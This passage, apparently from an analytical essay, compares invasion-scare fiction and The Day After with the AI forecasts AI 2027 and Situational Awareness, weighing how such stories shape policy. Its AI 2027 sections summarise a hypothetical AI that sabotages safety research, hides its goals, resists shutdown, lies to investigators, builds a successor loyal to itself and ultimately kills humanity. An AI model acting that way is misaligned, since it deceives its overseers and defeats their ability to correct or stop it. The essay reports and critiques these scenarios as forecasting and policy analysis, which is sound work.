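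Harcourt returned to the subject in May, in a lecture at what is now the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a society for the study of military affairs. To show how many ships an invader would need, he cited the Crimean campaign of 1854. Captain Robert Horne of the Royal Engineers then pointed out, from the official report, that the real number of transports was less than a quarter of Harcourt's figure. The strongest reply came from Chesney's elder brother Charles, a respected military historian. He wrote that for Harcourt to be right, the navy had to have its crews, keep its ships together and always be in the right place, and the whole army had to be waiting on the spot if an enemy slipped past. He showed that the reassuring scenario depended on many things happening in turn, which is a common objection to frightening scenarios.

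Harcourt withdrew in June and admitted that he was no expert. The officers had won by showing that an invasion was possible, but the claim they defeated was weak. Harcourt might have done better to argue that an invasion was unlikely.

### What the story changed

Clarke finds that pamphlet sales had collapsed by the end of September 1871 and that the panic was fading from memory by the following April. Politicians continued to use the title as shorthand. Philip Muntz, a Liberal MP, spoke in 1872 of a panic the previous year that publications like Chesney's had stimulated. Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer and Conservative MP, brought up the story in an 1877 debate on torpedoes.

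Kirkwood goes further and traces the army's manoeuvres of September 1871 to the story. The army deployed almost 33,000 men on the hills west of Dorking, and the attackers used a Prussian formation. Kirkwood's argument rests largely on timing and place, but the army had just watched Prussia defeat France, which was reason enough to practise against Prussian tactics, and an attack on London from the south coast has to cross those hills. By 1903 the government had also built thirteen forts to defend London, three of which overlooked the fictional battlefield. Kirkwood accepts that nobody can draw "a direct line of causation" from the story to forts that came decades later, but finds the resemblance striking.

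The literary scholar Michael Matin, who has studied the dispute at RUSI, is more cautious about invasion stories as a whole. He admits that their effects on attitudes and policy "must remain largely in the realm of speculation" (quoted in Melby, *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914*, 2019). Melby doubts the usual assumption that the stories sold because people feared invasion. Many readers may have enjoyed them as a spectacle they could imagine joining. If so, sales figures are weak evidence of how many people Chesney persuaded.

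Later admirers disagreed about what Chesney had achieved. In 1900 the military writer Spenser Wilkinson said that the story would surely have brought about the reform Chesney wanted if prosperity had not numbed the country, implying that it had failed. Fifteen years later the American publisher George Haven Putnam credited it with bringing the Volunteer Force into existence. This cannot be right, since Chesney's narrator is himself a Volunteer. Putnam was introducing *America Fallen*, a new invasion story set in the United States, so it suited him to present Chesney's story as a success.

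### The war that came

The invasion imagined in *The Battle of Dorking* never happened. Defenders of any warning, from Chesney's to *AI 2027*, can explain such an outcome by saying that people heeded it. This does not help Chesney much if he wanted conscription, because Britain did not introduce it until 1916 and still no German army landed. His supporters could answer that the navy kept the country safe, but his plot depends on most of the fleet being away.

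Chesney's imitators did better on some points. Clarke counted 321 stories of future war published by 1914 and elsewhere judged that their authors "failed lamentably" to foresee how the First World War would be fought. Wintjes (2023) disagrees in *'They got it all wrong!'*. Setting aside ordinary science fiction, Wintjes finds that stories responding to a particular political or military dispute describe mass armies, heavy firepower, ruined cities and enormous casualties. Many readers would take one battle in Louis Tracy's *The Final War* (1896) for a battle on the Western Front. More than 200,000 German soldiers attack a British and American bridgehead after a long bombardment. Machine guns and rifles bring down 15,000 of them in barely half an hour, and by evening the attackers have suffered close to 50,000 casualties.

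The main exception is the length of the war. The fictional wars tend to last a year at most, while the First World War lasted more than four. Wintjes explains that writers modelled their wars on recent ones, and France had lost the war of 1870–71 within months. The narrative form may have encouraged the same mistake, because a single decisive battle makes a better climax than years of attrition. Freedman considers this kind of knockout blow a persistent fantasy. The error is serious because a government that expects a short war has little reason to plan for a long one.

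Writers were also poor at predicting the enemy. Melby notes that in stories from 1896 alone, Britain fought the United States, fought the United States and France together, joined Austria against Russia and Turkey, and joined the United States against France and Germany. Chesney chose Germany because, after France's defeat, no other power could conceivably have invaded. According to Clarke, Britain and Germany stayed on good terms until Germany began building a large fleet in 1898. Freedman's remark that it is "easier to anticipate the hardware than the politics" fits these stories.

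A story can be influential and wrong. The invasion Chesney imagined never happened, but his story gave dozens of later writers a plot and gave politicians a phrase for the danger of invasion. His influence on what people wrote and argued about is easier to document than his influence on what the government did.

### A nuclear war in Kansas

Researchers were better prepared for *The Day After*, which the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, a record for a television film. US-Soviet relations were very tense. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in early November they nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. Millions of Americans supported a "freeze", an agreement that both sides would stop adding to their nuclear weapons.

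The film follows people around Kansas City and the university town of Lawrence. A farming family prepares for a wedding, and a doctor and his wife comfort each other by remembering that the Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully. When the missiles strike, the bride's fiancé dies in a fireball on his way to her. Squatters later kill her father, and radiation sickness kills many of the others. In the last scene, the dying doctor weeps in the ruins of his house.

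ABC called *The Day After* apolitical. Its makers turned down help from the Department of Defense, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, but they also cut a reference to the American missiles about to go to Europe. But after some officials suggested that Americans could survive a nuclear war in makeshift shelters, the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions of dollars to "call Ronald Reagan a liar".

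The film has sympathetic characters but no first move, since none of them argues for a policy or could have prevented the war. Campaigners for the freeze tried to supply one by organising viewing parties and sending out discussion guides, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes. One activist boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives were angry because they expected the film to be just as effective. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

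The White House interpreted *The Day After* differently. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz told ABC's viewers that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and that American policy had rested on this fact for decades. He saw the film as an argument for keeping a strong deterrent.

### What the surveys found

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random telephone surveys across the country on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. The researchers also looked at calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform people's views on armaments or nuclear war or set off a new antinuclear campaign. The one surprise was that it helped Reagan, through what the researchers call a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. Some people surveyed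 late in the evening may also have heard Shultz.

Overpeck cites other polls with similar results. One, by George Washington University, found no change in support for the freeze movement. Another, in *Time*, found that after watching, more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies and fewer thought nuclear war was likely. The expected panic did not occur either, and telephone lines for distressed viewers received few calls.

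Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion because they asked different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents reported thinking about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving one lower, and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. But they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film.

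These studies conflict less than they seem to. The telephone surveys measured opinions about policy, and support for a freeze was already high, so it could not rise much. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than fifty studies and reported that 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze. Fiske also found that most of them did nothing about it and doubted that they could make a difference. A film that made people feel even more helpless was a poor way to get them to act, whatever they told interviewers they intended to do.

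The timing of the surveys also mattered because Americans had been hearing about the film for weeks before the broadcast. A survey taken an hour before it began could not measure the effect of that publicity. Schofield and Pavelchak started earlier and found that many of the changes had occurred across their whole sample, including people who never watched. They suggest that the controversy contributed to the film's impact. Other news in those weeks could have had the same effect. Experimenters in a laboratory can decide at random who reads a story, but nobody could do that with a film that more than half the country's adults chose to watch.

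Overpeck describes a news programme that interviewed two families about the film. They had campaigned on opposite sides: the Levys favoured deterrence and the Bartons favoured the freeze. Both families thought the film opposed deterrence, but the Levys called it propaganda, while the Bartons called it a slap in the face to the complacent. Neither family changed its mind. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports much the same result for *Amerika*, a later ABC series about life under Soviet occupation. Before it aired, 45 percent of the sample thought the United States spent too much on its military, and afterwards 42 percent of those who had watched it did.

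### One important viewer

Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, says that Reagan watched the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast, against his chief of staff's objections. Reagan wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

The diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but the rest of the entry complicates Craig's argument. Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers* quotes Reagan's reaction that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". This was already his policy. Two days after the broadcast, he said in public that people had learned nothing new from the film. In his memoirs, according to Overpeck, he connected the film with his decision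 to speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield he had announced seven months before the screening. He also went ahead with the new missiles in Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy, and more than a year passed before the two governments resumed arms talks.

A story could matter a great deal by moving one powerful person, even if it left the polls unchanged. Reagan is a plausible case, since the film shook him and his policy later softened. But the airliner and the NATO exercise belong to the same few months, and nobody can separate their effects from the film's. If *The Day After* did push him towards negotiation, it did not win him over to the freeze, and he was still sending missiles to Europe at the time.

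## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. They say they were trying to predict the future accurately, whereas George Chesney invented a German invasion to get the British army to reform. Their story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its research. In one of the two endings, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, people settle the solar system.

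*AI 2027* is a descriptive scenario, meaning that it tries to show what will happen. The team writes that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. But they also hoped to start a public conversation about how to steer towards better futures. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that readers find a scenario "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The aims of predicting accurately and prompting discussion can conflict, because if a forecast moves people to act, their actions may prevent the predicted events.

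### From a blog post to a scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year guess at how AI would develop. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that AI models would work through problems in writing before answering, that the United States would restrict chip exports to China, and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. Alexander, a popular blogger, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but listed some exceptions. The export controls came in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda never came.

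OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 after a public falling-out and founded the AI Futures Project, a small research group, to write the sequel he had promised. Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster, wrote a first draft in early 2024. Larsen, who had run a policy group, joined about six months later, and Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security. Kokotajlo provided the overall vision. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks the rewriting was probably a large part of why the scenario succeeded.

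The team wrote one period at a time. They started with the months up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, many times, as they explain in the print edition. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

This method has much in common with Freedman's idea of a script, since whoever writes each period has to decide how rivals and governments will respond to the one before. But Freedman would commit only to the first move and leave the rest loose, while AI 2027 describes 2030 almost as concretely as 2025. The team chose this level of detail because vague claims about the future are hard to dispute and impossible to grade.

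The website also has research supplements with numerical forecasts, but Lifland told Filan that the story only partly dramatises them. The team estimated computing power early and used those estimates more or less directly in the plot. It forecast the arrival of advanced AI late, when moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so those forecasts mainly explained dates the team had already chosen. To decide the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and picked the most likely one, which Lifland recalled giving a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

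### From coding agents to a committee vote

In *AI 2027*, the AI agents of mid-2025 can order a burrito but bungle so many tasks that few people use them. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to beat its American competitors and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress 50% faster. China's leader responds by starting to merge his country's AI research into a single effort. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

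Progress now accelerates because each model helps build the next. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better and faster than any human. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and the company's researchers can barely follow.

Agent-4 is also misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process could not tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The older Agent-3 then finds that Agent-4 performs better on some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, which suggests that Agent-4 had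 been using part of its ability to sabotage the work.

In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times. After a public outcry, the government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. DeepCent is two months behind. Readers then choose an ending.

If the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which makes itself indispensable to the company and then to the government. China's leader, frightened by his own researchers' warnings, offers major concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Both countries let their AIs build robot factories and weapons. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a new system, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AIs' goals. By mid-2030 people are in its way, and it kills them with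 biological weapons.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. It cuts off the memory that copies of Agent-4 share and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies until their lies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, but reasons in English that people can read. The president forces five trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. An apparently obedient superintelligence follows in April 2028. China's misaligned AI betrays its government in a secret deal, and in 2030 a bloodless coup replaces the Communist Party. Countries join a world government that the United States obviously controls.

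### Who gets to act

OpenBrain is the main character until about September 2027, and Agent-4 is the main character after that. Company executives, the two countries' leaders and the committee's ten voters make nearly all the important human decisions. Other people mostly react. American voters dislike OpenBrain and worry about their jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and Britain's AI safety institute does not learn what OpenBrain has built. The Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily". The whistleblower is the only person outside power who changes the plot, and the committee might never have met otherwise.

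The team does not ask anyone to make a first move, but they write that slowing down is a better choice than racing. They would not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, because it rests on optimistic assumptions about how quickly researchers could solve the technical problem. Lifland said they had tried to write a version with a longer, safer pause but could not make the international politics believable, which he thought was worth knowing. The failed attempt may also show how much the team's ideas about governments had limited the endings they could imagine.

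### Readers, including a vice president

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Team members spoke at Harvard and at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, recommended the scenario while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios and took bets from sceptics. One reader soon wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the 2030s.

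The best-known reader was Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause as well, Americans might be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

This is almost exactly the argument that leads OpenBrain to disaster in the race ending, so Vance may have taken the scenario as a reason to beat China as much as a warning about misaligned AI. Inference Magazine's review also describes the plot as a race between two nationalised efforts, though in Alexander's own summary the American government stops short of full nationalisation.

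The plot gives some support to each reading. In the race ending, China wants to stop, America refuses, and everyone dies. In the happier ending, America returns to racing after a few months, under the slogan "We win, they lose", and gets most of what it could want. An official who studied only the outcomes might decide to slow down briefly and then win. But Vance's answer is poor evidence that the story influenced him either way, since he had already warned European governments against excessive AI regulation that February.

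### Does one forecast narrow the choice?

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at the AI company Anthropic, objected soon after publication that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast conversation with Jessica Dai, Huang said that forecasters with impressive credentials can make one future look inevitable, and that people then act on the prediction and help to bring it about. Huang compared this to venture capital, where excitement about a product attracts the money that makes it win.

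Huang also complained that the story gives readers nothing to do. A friend who worked in AI safety found it depressing, and even Huang, who works in the field, could not see where her own decisions would matter. She found it bleak that the choice between extinction and a settled galaxy depended on two people changing their votes on a committee. She would have preferred a story that showed where people could change the outcome.

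By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that the team did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted it had enough influence to create one. The team would publish a positive vision and recommendations later, and these would make more sense to people who understood where the world was heading by default. He also thought a broad public debate was better than asking a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence and asked why the team had not waited and published everything together.

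Kokotajlo's doubt about his influence looks weaker now that a vice president has read the scenario. His point about order is more persuasive, since few people want a remedy for a problem they have not heard of. The team published its recommendations in 2026 as another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, but for more than a year readers had only the warning. Surveys around *The Day After* suggest one risk of giving a warning without recommendations, because people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war after the broadcast and its publicity. Nobody appears to have surveyed readers of *AI 2027* in the same way, so Huang's fear about its effect on them remains plausible but untested.

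### What the defenders could do

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts fast progress for the sake of argument but objects to the ending, in which the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet even the scenario's bad future has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and people with medicine that good should be much harder to kill with a virus.

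In Buterin's example, better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, instant testing might cut it to a third of that, and modest improvements to people's immune systems might reduce it by another third. Together, these would make the disease about 18 times less contagious, enough to stop even measles from spreading. Similarly, an AI that can find every flaw in a program can help the programmer fix them all before release. People could also run their own AI, loyal only to them, to warn them of manipulation. These defences could help without guaranteeing survival, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

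Kokotajlo answered in the online discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, at least until it is too late. An AI that claims to protect its user might therefore be working against them. This is a good reply to the proposal for a personal AI guard, but a weaker one to air filters and ultraviolet lamps, which don't depend on a loyal AI. Those would fail because the misaligned AI has captured governments and the media by 2030, so nobody would see any need to install them. Buterin concedes that his defences require local authorities that the AI does not control.

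The disagreement is therefore about the years before 2030, when people still run their own institutions. If Buterin is right, governments should spread defensive technology widely and be wary of letting any one company, even a well-meaning one, get far ahead. In the scenario's happier ending, OpenBrain instead ends up with half the world's AI computing power.

Wei Dai, another critic, thought the slowdown ending made the AI too weak. Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could presumably see that the committee was about to act, yet it lets the committee cut off its shared memory without resisting. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested explanations, such as the committee acting in secret, but conceded that readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the ending.

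### A long chain of steps

Dai, Huang's interviewer, distrusted the scenario partly because of her experience in school debating. Debate teams built long chains of events to argue that passing some law, or failing to pass it, would kill everyone. Their conclusions were absurd even though they had research for every step.

Suppose a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten happening is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. A reader who finds each step believable may still think the ending probable, since people often judge a detailed story more likely than a bare claim. But if each step has a 95 percent chance, the chance of all ten is about 60 percent, and nobody can measure the difference between 80 and 95 percent for events like these. One step can also make the next more likely. For example, if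 AI has automated coding, it has a better chance of automating the rest of AI research.

A fair critic also has to ask which steps the ending needs. It does not need the biological weapons, because Lifland considers disaster "overdetermined" once misaligned AIs run everything. It may not need the theft of Agent-2, since American companies could race one another. It depends more on Agent-3 and Agent-4 reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read. The team writes that if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment more easily and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

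Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. Five mutually exclusive routes to disaster, each with an 11 percent chance, would add up to a 55 percent chance of disaster. But real routes tend to share steps. Every version of an AI takeover requires an AI that is misaligned and very powerful, so any doubt that such an AI will exist lowers the chance of them all.

Lifland pointed out the opposite danger, that a writer who always chooses the likeliest next event will produce a future that is too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen. But over the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63 percent. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises, even though critics would have attacked each one.

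He readily agrees that many details are unlikely. He says the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the main questions, such as when AI would automate research, whether it would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, and then filled in the rest. That is a reasonable way to write, but readers cannot easily tell the main claims from the details added around them. Huang had the same trouble when she tried to work out which claims the team would stand behind.

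### The timeline model

The forecasting model drew more technical criticism. It used measurements by METR, a research organisation that tracks how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. This length had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The team gave considerable weight to the possibility that the doubling would keep speeding up.

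That assumption leads to the strange result that AI can handle tasks of any length by a fixed date, whether it starts with tasks of an hour or of a second. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. One critic, Peter Johnson, said that on this model even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach human-level AI within a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted that the method was quick and dirty but answered that it was never meant for arbitrary starting points. The group also said it had relied more on a second model, which estimated the gaps between test scores and real work.

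In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of both models. Titotal found that a graph the team had shared online did not match what their model typically produced, and that part of the second model conflicted with the first. The team apologised for the graph, dropped one of its arguments for accelerating progress and agreed that the inconsistent part might be better left out. In July the team made changes that moved the model's median a year and a half later.

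Steve Newman, another critic, questioned the forecast's account of what happens after AI automates coding. The team had estimated that people working without AI would need about a hundred years to get from that point to full superintelligence, and that AI would cut this to about one. Newman put the necessary speed-up at 250-fold and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If even 0.4 percent of the original work cannot go faster, the total can never speed up more than 250-fold. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best humans at every research task leaves no slow human part. But he accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be a serious limit, and that the important question was how far better judgement could make up for it.

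The model served more to explain the dates than to produce them, so its faults do not refute the story, but they do remove some of its apparent support. Many readers could not check the mathematics and may have trusted the plot partly because it came with charts.

### The title year and the medians

Alexander subtitled his announcement of *AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When work began, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion was 2027, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after then. By publication his median was 2028, and the other team members had later medians, some in the early 2030s. The team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely year and because, Alexander admitted, "it would be annoying to change". He told Astral Codex Ten readers to think of it as a fast scenario, at around the 80th percentile for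 speed.

The most likely year and the median year can easily differ. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, 2029 12 percent and 2030 10 percent, and spreads the rest over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. Delays can produce this pattern. The team gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. A story made of likely events would leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66 percent.

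The title *AI 2027* conveys none of this, and people remembered the year. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained of substantial errors in this and similar articles. Journalists had compared the team's old most likely year with its new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. In the copy posted on the forum LessWrong, the team conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently.

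The AI 2027 team's timelines lengthened during 2025 and have since shortened. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The team's summer update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

That update also changed what the dates mean. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. So if the team's warnings helped cause a slowdown, AI's later arrival would not count against the forecast. Chesney set no such condition in advance, so his defenders could only claim afterwards that the public had listened.

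### Grading the forecast

The AI Futures Project assessed its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and most of the other predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on one coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the 85 percent the team had predicted. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the leading American companies were within about two months of one another.

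The summary figure depends on the method. The team averaged the results by category, but averaging each prediction separately gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The team preferred the lower figures because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. The measure that lagged most was how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

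People who grade their own forecasts may be tempted to grade leniently, although this team chose the harsher method. An outsider runs *AI 2027 Tracker*, which gives every prediction a status and lists the evidence for and against it. AI agents gather the evidence, and the owner approves each change. The tracker is a useful check on the team's grading, but not a fully independent one, because the owner uses that grading as a reference point.

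By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that real events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The team judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but called the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI companies or given them overwhelming priority. Their estimate that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind held up well. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI. This record fits Freedman's remark that hardware is easier to anticipate than politics, as do the invasion stories written before 1914.

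Later evidence is also mixed. Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined annual revenue rate of $100 billion by July, so at least one of them was close to or above the $55 billion that the scenario gave the leading company for 2026. Research automation is behind the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering in January 2027. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, whereas the scenario has a superhuman one in August 2027.

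Even if every prediction so far had come true, that would be little evidence for the part of the story that made it famous. The team warned that its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that everything after that was much less certain. The team estimated that, at three-quarters of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. No one would find out until after that whether an AI like Agent-4 turns against the company that made it.

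## Situational Awareness and the story of a national race

In *AI 2027*, the race between the United States and China ends in disaster unless someone slows down. Ten months before it was published, Aschenbrenner (2024) told a similar story in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, but his lesson was that America has to win. He predicts superintelligence by the end of the decade and expects the US government to take charge of building it.

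Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, on a team that studied how to control superintelligence. The company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said he was fired over a memo he had written criticising the company's security, but OpenAI denied that this was the reason. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the essays to be something like George Kennan's "Long Telegram" of 1946, the cable that warned Washington about the Soviet Union a year before Kennan's "X" article.

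### From trend lines to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner starts with the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when he says OpenAI's models advanced from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Developers used more computing power and found more efficient algorithms. They also removed limits that kept models from using abilities they already had, which he calls "unhobbling". His main example is the change from a chatbot to an agent that can carry out tasks.

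Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Computing power grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithms improve at the same rate. Together they produce a tenfold gain each year and a 10,000-fold gain over four years, before any gain from unhobbling. He expects this to produce another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student. He therefore calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in the Situational Awareness chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*.

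Companies could then set hundreds of millions of copies of such an AI to work on AI research. Aschenbrenner thinks the copies could fit ten years of algorithmic progress, a 100,000-fold gain at the usual rate, into a year or less. AI would quickly go from human level to far beyond it.

Researchers can measure the trend in computing power, but the comparison with schoolchildren is only an analogy, and nothing guarantees that each tenfold increase brings the same gain in ability. The last stage also assumes that automated researchers can speed up every part of the work, which critics of *AI 2027* later disputed. Still, Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked a set of Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on track.

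### Why America has to win

The leading character is the United States, and the rival is China. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. An American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, destroyed a large, entrenched Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and the Iraqis more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading country might even be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by using sensors to find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

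Chinese models were behind in 2024, but Aschenbrenner saw a clear way for China to catch up. It could already make respectable AI chips, though these gave a third to half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's. In the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the best algorithms, because American companies guarded them poorly.

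Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would also make AI safer. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that it still controlled its AI, whereas a two-month lead would force it to rush through the most dangerous period. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because countries would gain too much by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government that secretly restarted its work could win before anyone responded.

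He would therefore negotiate only once America was clearly winning, unlike the *AI 2027* team, whose later scenario proposes a US-China deal as policy. Under his deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the intentions of China's leaders. He expects them to "wake up" to AGI for the same reasons as American officials and then to compete as hard as they can. Freedman counts empathy among the strategic virtues, but Aschenbrenner shows only a little of it, because the China in his story is largely a copy of the United States with worse motives. He pays little attention to what Chinese leaders might fear, including an American project to make their nuclear weapons useless.

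### The Project

In Situational Awareness, *IV. The Project* describes the first move as "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. The government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and nationalisation would not be necessary.

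Aschenbrenner usually favours private enterprise, but he does not think a start-up can handle superintelligence. He argues that no private company could keep out Chinese intelligence alone. A chief executive with sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas the armed forces answer to elected leaders and the courts. Competing companies would also find it hard to delay a dangerous model, and only a government could enforce limits on other countries.

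He also plans for a coalition, to which Britain would bring Google DeepMind. Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip industry, and other NATO members would add industrial capacity. He bases this on the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries would share the benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own.

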